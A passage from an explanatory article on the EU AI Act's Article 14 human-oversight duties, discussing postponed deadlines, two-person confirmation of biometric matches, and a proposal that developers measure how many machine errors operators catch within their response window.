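| Minimum catch rate | None | None in its design requirements | None |

Article 14 has no bearing on the targeting debate, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The Act originally scheduled Article 14's duties for 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

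Article 14 comes closest to setting a number in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law can exempt some police and border uses. Separate confirmation should help if the two people make different mistakes. If each missed 30% of wrong matches independently, they would both miss only 9%. But if both see the software's result first and have two seconds to look, they may well make the same mistakes.

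Lawmakers have good reasons not to write a single number of seconds into a general law, since a hiring manager and a missile crew need very different amounts of time. The share of errors that reviewers catch is closer to what matters, but a company could pass such a test by planting easy errors, and a catch rate that is acceptable for spam filters would be far too low for air strikes.

A more flexible rule would require developers to measure the catch rate at their intended response window, using errors chosen by an independent tester, and to report it with the share of correct actions that operators stopped. Regulators already ask for comparable evidence about machines. The Department of Defense requires demonstrations of a weapon's performance under realistic conditions, and the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' accuracy. Testing the operator and the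 interface in the same trials would show whether the person can correct the machine in the time available.
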